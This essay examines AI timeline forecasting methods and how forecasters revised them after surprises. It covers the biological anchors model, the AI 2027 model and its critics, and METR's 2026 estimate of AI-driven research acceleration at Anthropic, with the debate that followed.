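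On the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test didn't determine the future growth rate. The test also probably overstates how well the two lines predict, because people already knew in April 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend.

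*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows the risk of skipping this test. It replaces METR's exponential with S-shaped curves for base capabilities and for reasoning, and predicts that progress will soon level off unless there are major breakthroughs. Because there were so few AI models to study, it judged the curves by how well they fitted the data used to estimate them. But a good fit to the rising part of a curve is weak evidence that the curve will level off. Later measurements don't show a plateau. Progress on the measure in *TasteVal* has sped up since December 2025, and Epoch AI finds that its capability index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

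New data take time to arrive. In the toy forecast, if growth over another year exactly matched the prediction of either the 7-month or the 4-month candidate, the result would favor that candidate by 27 to 1. The forecaster can test the replacement sooner on existing data that nobody used to build it. For example, someone who built a model from time horizons could test it on mathematics scores, although the two tend to rise together. The forecaster can also publish the replacement's predictions immediately. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's members found it useful to record their 2025 predictions in advance and compare them with events. While waiting for results, the forecaster can use both models and shift weight between them.

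### After several misses in the same direction

In 2022 Eli Lifland reviewed two years of his own forecasts in *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, partly because he had overlooked how many easy improvements would follow the surge of interest in language models after GPT-3. He moved his median for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from roughly 2060 to 2050. He called his method "very brittle" because he was adjusting by how surprised he felt, without a clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

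A commenter proposed two responses. The first was that Lifland should also expect human-level AI sooner, since the forecasts had all erred toward slow progress. The second was that he should rely more on general rates of technological progress, because detailed models of AI kept failing. The commenter had roughly estimated how long other great technical challenges took to solve, which suggested a median of about 35 years. The commenter would then shorten that because AI was moving quickly.

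Lifland was cautious about the first suggestion because he didn't want to update too strongly on a few data points. He cited *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, which found weak evidence of the opposite error. He considered MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that result.

Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next result will also be above the forecast depends on the forecaster's starting point. A forecaster with no prior view of the direction of errors would, after two results above the forecast, expect a third with 75% probability. If the two misses had the same cause and count as one, the figure is 67%. If they count separately but the forecaster's earlier record was equivalent to 20 errors, split evenly above and below the forecast, it is only 55%. The Metaculus result was a reason to start closer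 to that evenly split record than to no prior view. But this calculation ignores the size of the misses.

A forecaster who expects the next forecast to be too slow again should revise it now, so that errors in either direction seem equally likely. Progress did speed up in 2024, so the commenter's first suggestion looks better in hindsight than Lifland's caution. But the benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. The one for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and Epoch AI thought forecasters as a group shouldn't change much in response, which is sensible because the error was so small.

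Lifland found the second suggestion generally reasonable. But 35 years from 2022 is 2057, which is later than his new median. Without an adjustment for the speed of AI, following the suggestion would have made his forecast later in response to unexpectedly fast progress. General rates of progress are a useful check on a detailed model that has failed, but they leave out the evidence that it failed. Specialist knowledge may not be a reliable remedy either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks that resolved by mid-2025.

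Lifland also moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. This revision was rightly larger than the one for transformative AI, because the Olympiad closely resembles the MATH benchmark.

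## How AI forecasters responded to surprises

Few timeline models have been public long enough for events to contradict them. Cotra's 2020 model is one of them, and its forecast now looks about two decades too late. The AI Futures Project has published and revised several models since April 2025, and its forecasts have missed in both directions. Both public records are detailed enough to show which parts of the models forecasters changed and which they kept.

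### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra used a method called biological anchors to estimate when effective compute will reach the amount needed to train a transformative AI. She averaged several estimates of that amount, called anchors, based mainly on analogies with the human brain. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Her median date for reaching the required amount was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median moved to 2043.

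John Crox reviewed Davidson's model in 2025 with figures from Epoch AI, which had five more years of data. Astral Codex Ten gives his comparison. (The 2.8 in this table follows from the two figures below it.)

| Yearly growth | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
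| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithms account for about three quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra and Davidson had also left out the fact that companies would lengthen their training runs.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that AGI needs about 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year from 2020, the number of years to AGI is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of that factor.

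| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Computing power corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Davidson's full model gives 2043 with the old inputs and 2030 with the new ones, so this simple division comes within two years of it both times. The brain analogies drew most of the criticism, but in this calculation they mattered less than the growth rate, because at the assumed growth a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only 1.8 years.

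Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. It found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.7 times a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slow on tasks like AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the easy improvements.

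### Whether only an input failed

Astral Codex Ten concludes that one badly estimated parameter ruined an otherwise impressive forecast. The calculation above supports this explanation for the forecast's date, because correcting only the estimate for algorithms removes nine of the ten years between the first and last rows.

Marius Hobbhahn's objection to fixed inputs also explains why the model gave less than a 10% chance to the dates forecasters favored by early 2026. The model fixed the growth rate and included uncertainty only in other quantities, such as the computing power AGI would need, so it gave no probability to growth of 10.7 times a year. When the data came in, Bayes' rule could not update the fixed rate, and somebody had to change it by hand. Fixing a quantity is a choice about the model's structure, because changing the fixed value does not restore the missing uncertainty.

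A distribution would have helped less than one might expect. Cotra also had a summary of an older study of six areas of computing, in which halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. The new figure of 3.0 times a year means halving every 7.6 months, which is well outside that range. Even the fastest rate in the older study, combined with the assumed growth in computing power, moves the date in the rough calculation only from 2042 to 2037. To assign a reasonable probability to the actual rate, Cotra would have needed a much wider range than her evidence suggested. Such a wide range is hard to justify for one input among many, but easier once someone has noticed that the whole forecast depends on that input. The blogger Nostalgebraist did notice, arguing that an apparently complicated model could depend on one or two parameters and mentioning algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

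Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's method itself was flawed. He distrusted the anchors and expected a change in how people build AI that no measure of algorithmic efficiency could capture. No such change had happened by early 2026. Astral Codex Ten identifies one break in the trends since 2020. Time horizons began to rise faster around 2024 as AI models did more computing while answering. Cotra's model didn't include that quantity, and the break was probably too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude.

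Yudkowsky's other doubt, about the anchors, is still unresolved. The model's central assumption is that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches a requirement estimated from the brain, and nobody can check that before AGI exists. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with what other forecasters believed in 2026, but that doesn't show the date is right. The most plausible anchor, a human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as the weighted average of all the anchors. This is mildly reassuring, though Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that it may have been luck.

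The evidence supports changing the growth rate and giving it a distribution, but it doesn't yet support discarding the anchors. By 2022 Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The AI Futures Project's first model accompanied AI 2027 in April 2025. That summer a blogger who writes as titotal argued that the modeling behind the scenario looked more rigorous than it was. One target was a growth curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then all the doublings together take

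$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots) = 10\,T$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10*T* months, whatever its length today. If the next doubling takes five months, this happens in 50 months. Much of a forecast made with this curve comes from the assumed 10%. Assuming 5% instead would double the time to 100 months, and a few years of noisy measurements aren't enough to distinguish the two.

AI Futures Project argued in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that the model should still inform decisions. It compared the model to wargames, which armies rightly use even though nobody can predict the course of a war. The group also recommended plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty about AI, including the possibility that AGI comes soon. These are good reasons to make a forecast and to prepare for early dates, but they would apply equally to a model with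 a different growth curve.

### A slower year than expected

Surprises in 2025 also included slower progress than expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, had thought that much larger training runs might produce a jump in ability that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. By August, after the release of GPT-5, the best horizon was only a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate, but the jump had not happened. Greenblatt lengthened his timelines in response.

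Greenblatt updated within his model. He had given some probability to a jump, and when it didn't happen, he shifted probability from it to his other hypotheses. He had no reason to question anything else, because the outcome was close to what those hypotheses predicted.

The update caused a problem later. A slow year is good evidence against a jump in that year but weaker evidence against one in the next, and a forecaster who treats the two alike will be unprepared for a late acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated a speedup well above that range for Anthropic.

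### The rebuilt model and its first inputs

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model, which pushed its forecasts back by several years. It attributed a significant part of the delay to lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The project changed the model's structure as well as its inputs, though no surprising measurement had forced it to. People found most of the old model's faults by examining the model itself, which no predictive check would have required them to do.

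The change turned out to be in the wrong direction. Eleven months later, the forecasters were most surprised by this same quantity, AI's effect on the pace of research, which was higher than the rebuilt model allowed. Correcting the earlier model was still right, because it contained real errors. But when two errors partly cancel, correcting only one can make the forecast worse until someone finds the other.

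The forecasters next had to revise their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time. The table compares these estimates with METR's. The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| METR, AI models from 2019 to 2025 | 7 months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, December 2025 | 5.5 months |
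| Lifland, April 2026 | 4.5 months |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 4 months |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months |

Kokotajlo and colleagues' December figure was already shorter than METR's long-run one. The figures they chose in April were shorter still, though not as short as METR's November estimate. They wrote that AI coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. They did not say how improbable that progress had been under their model.

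Not all of this reflected faster progress. METR had also released a new version of its task suite, which showed a steeper trend than the old one. A forecaster checking for bad data would want to separate the effect of the new suite from that of faster progress, because a change in measurement is not evidence that AI has accelerated. The new models METR had tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, did provide additional evidence, since they stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024.

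Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings. These would have taken about nine months at his old doubling time, or six at his new one. His median moved by about 18 months in all, so on this rough calculation, between a third and a half of the move came from his impression of one AI model. The real share may differ because the full forecasting model doesn't assume steady growth. Lifland's median moved about as far, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the group reported the shorter requirement only for Kokotajlo. The group also gave a little weight to the views of some AI company researchers, who still expected automated research even sooner.

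All these changes adjusted inputs and left the structure unchanged. Each was reasonable, but repeated input changes in one direction are also evidence that the structure may be wrong. The forecaster who assumed constant growth and measured 1, 2, 3 and 4 doublings could also have kept the model by raising its growth rate every year. The AI Futures Project's model does allow growth to accelerate, so its revisions are weaker evidence against it than that forecaster's would be against a constant-growth model.

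### Three methods that agreed

Of the three methods in the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues preferred the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They were less uncertain about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than about its time horizon.

In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2 at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would give an uplift of 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This gave a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

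The present uplift was hard to measure. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic had given an average of 4. Putting such figures into the simple method shows how much depends on them:

| Present uplift | Doubling time of the excess | Date of the Automated Coder |
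|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought it was longer than 3.5.

The forecasters were surprised that the three methods agreed. They took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust, and they hardly changed their dates.

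The agreement between the three methods tested less of the model than it appeared to. All three estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. The rest of the model then determines how fast effective compute grows and how much AI adds to that growth. Because all three forecasts rely on the same growth assumptions, their agreement is evidence about the compute needed but can't reveal an error in how fast compute grows.

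A better test would have compared the model's intermediate predictions with data not used to set its inputs. For example, the model predicted the speed-up from AI in the autumn of 2026, and METR published an estimate of that speed-up within three months.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It interviewed about 15 staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

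According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR concluded overall that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

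Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

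### What the forecasters changed in November

Lifland and colleagues based their AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 on METR's two figures, 1.9 and 80%. The first figure is 0.9 above 1, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. They called this level of acceleration "very unexpected". Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given it a probability of less than 4%.

Their forecasts became much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected AGI soonest, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task, which is close to AGI as defined here, would exist before 2028. They considered many kinds of evidence but said the METR report influenced them more than any other.

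In November 2026, the forecasters discarded the model's old dates. They produced their filtered forecast without changing the model's structure or inputs. They then examined why the model had been wrong, considering both different parameters and different modeling, but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

Keeping only the simulated trajectories that match a surprise can make the forecast depend on a part of the model that nobody had much reason to check. If fewer than 4% of trajectories reached the observed speed-up, that part had seemed almost irrelevant in August. The forecasters found a sign of trouble when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The predicted dates moved later, because the typical trajectory that matched November had been rising too fast to match May as well.

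To their credit, the forecasters also used methods other than the filtered model. Besides the extrapolations that gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, they extended the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI had automated, which gave late 2027. Another method, based on how much speed-up each point on the capabilities index brings, gave July or December 2027, depending on whether they trusted staff surveys. But several of these methods depend on Anthropic's data or its employees' reports, so their agreement raises the same question as the agreement in August.

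Whether progress was ahead of AI 2027 depended on the measure. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the move from full coding automation to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. In August the group estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November it judged AI's contribution to the pace of research to be five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who watched only the aggregate of benchmark scores and other published measures could have missed the change in AI's contribution to research, which most affects what happens next.

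### How large the surprise was

The 1.7 is a product of two uncertain estimates. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other values that METR or its critics considered plausible.

| Overall acceleration | AI-driven speed-up if AI caused 80% | If AI caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

The values at the top are close to what Greenblatt had expected for the year. The ones at the bottom would be a far bigger surprise than the forecasters reported.

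Uncertainty this large should also limit how far the model moves. Suppose its median for November had been a speed-up of 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and that both this prediction and METR's estimate of 1.7 have normal errors on a logarithmic scale. If the two are equally uncertain, Bayes' rule puts the new median halfway between them on that scale, at about 1.46. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is at least as wide as the model's would be under these assumptions, so keeping only trajectories close to 1.7 would treat the estimate as more exact than it is. Moving all the way to 1.7 makes sense only if the model has lost its credibility, and then its predictions of what happens after the speed-up reaches 1.7 deserve less trust too.

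Some observers weren't surprised. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he described many of the November revisions as corrections by people who had failed to update earlier. He still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people now expected superintelligence that year.

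His complaint is partly about access to evidence. Scores for released models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation less plausible. Outsiders couldn't have run this check, but they could have given more weight to the companies' own reports.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

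If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute stays on its old trend, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth, so they must improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast.
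2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first increases, research labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, it might need to be about 10 times.

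Epoch AI's figures from the biological anchors case lead to a similar result for the first step. Algorithms improve by a factor of 3.0 a year and effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7, so algorithms account for 46% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. To double the overall growth rate without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work about 12 times as fast. Cotra thought this matched her estimate of 10 times surprisingly well, though she considered her estimate very uncertain. She called METR's report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

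Karthik Tadepalli had used similar reasoning when he explained METR's report and largely supported its findings, but he then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that even a sevenfold speed-up has implausible implications. It would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI.

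The 98% fits a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that a sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff. The 91% follows from an equation of Greenblatt's, in which software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Here a sevenfold increase in labor has about the same effect as an elevenfold increase in compute, so losing AI would be as bad as cutting compute to about one eleventh.

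OpenAI had asked its researchers nearly the same question, and the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, Tadepalli calculated that AI sped up labor by a factor of about 1.3 but overall progress by only 10% to 12%. He expected the true speed-up to be slightly higher.

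The survey is useful because respondents reported what they would sacrifice, which is harder to exaggerate than a multiple. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out the benefit people already got from that model, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. The two kinds of self-report differ so widely that neither is enough to determine how much AI contributed.

### Research compute as a rival explanation

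METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic would almost certainly have increased its experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. If experimental compute had grown to twice its usual level, Greenblatt's model would predict 1.24 times the overall progress with no additional help from AI.

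*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that allowing for growth in research compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%. Greenblatt's equation shows roughly how. If labor and research compute grow by the same factor, labor supplies 55% of their joint effect on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives AI a 44% share, so an overall acceleration of 1.9 implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.4.

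A reasonable answer is that if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. That may be good enough for assigning credit, but a timeline model needs to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of extra compute, because better AI can increase research labor again next year, while research compute can't grow faster than its trend forever. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much its research compute grew, and METR didn't verify how the company divided its compute.

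Tadepalli also questioned the step from automating AI research to automating other work. METR's evidence concerns how fast AI is taking over AI research. Many people with long timelines expect that a superhuman researcher would still be slowed by other bottlenecks, such as collecting data in fields where answers are hard to check. The METR report gives them no reason to change that view, so the surprise should move forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher more than forecasts of AGI.

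### Redacted evidence and Google DeepMind

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing, as Cotra notes, so readers can't check the 80% figure.

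An outside forecaster therefore has to treat METR's conclusion partly as expert testimony. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer there. These are reasons to trust its honesty. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's, who had seen more of the data than outsiders, were uncertain how to combine them.

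Another company's experience could show whether the acceleration was limited to Anthropic. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Yet in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that he meant AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors.

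Both statements could be true. AI can do a lot of the work on a new model without making the whole process much faster, if the remaining human steps limit the speed. The lab may also have sped up between the two dates. But the October finding deserves more weight as evidence about overall speed, because "a major factor" is a chief executive's unquantified description in an interview, not a measurement.

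Tadepalli saw Google DeepMind's recent success as evidence against a large role for AI-driven research. DeepMind's public models had caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though both companies supposedly had better internal AI to help them. Its results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. He granted that the gap between the companies' unreleased models might still be wide. More computing power or a good set of ideas could also explain DeepMind's recovery, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

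Further measurements could help distinguish between these explanations. If AI labor is the main cause, Anthropic's pace should keep rising as its models improve, and other companies should show the same acceleration once their internal models reach a similar level. If extra research compute explains much of the acceleration, the pace should stop rising when compute growth returns to its usual rate.
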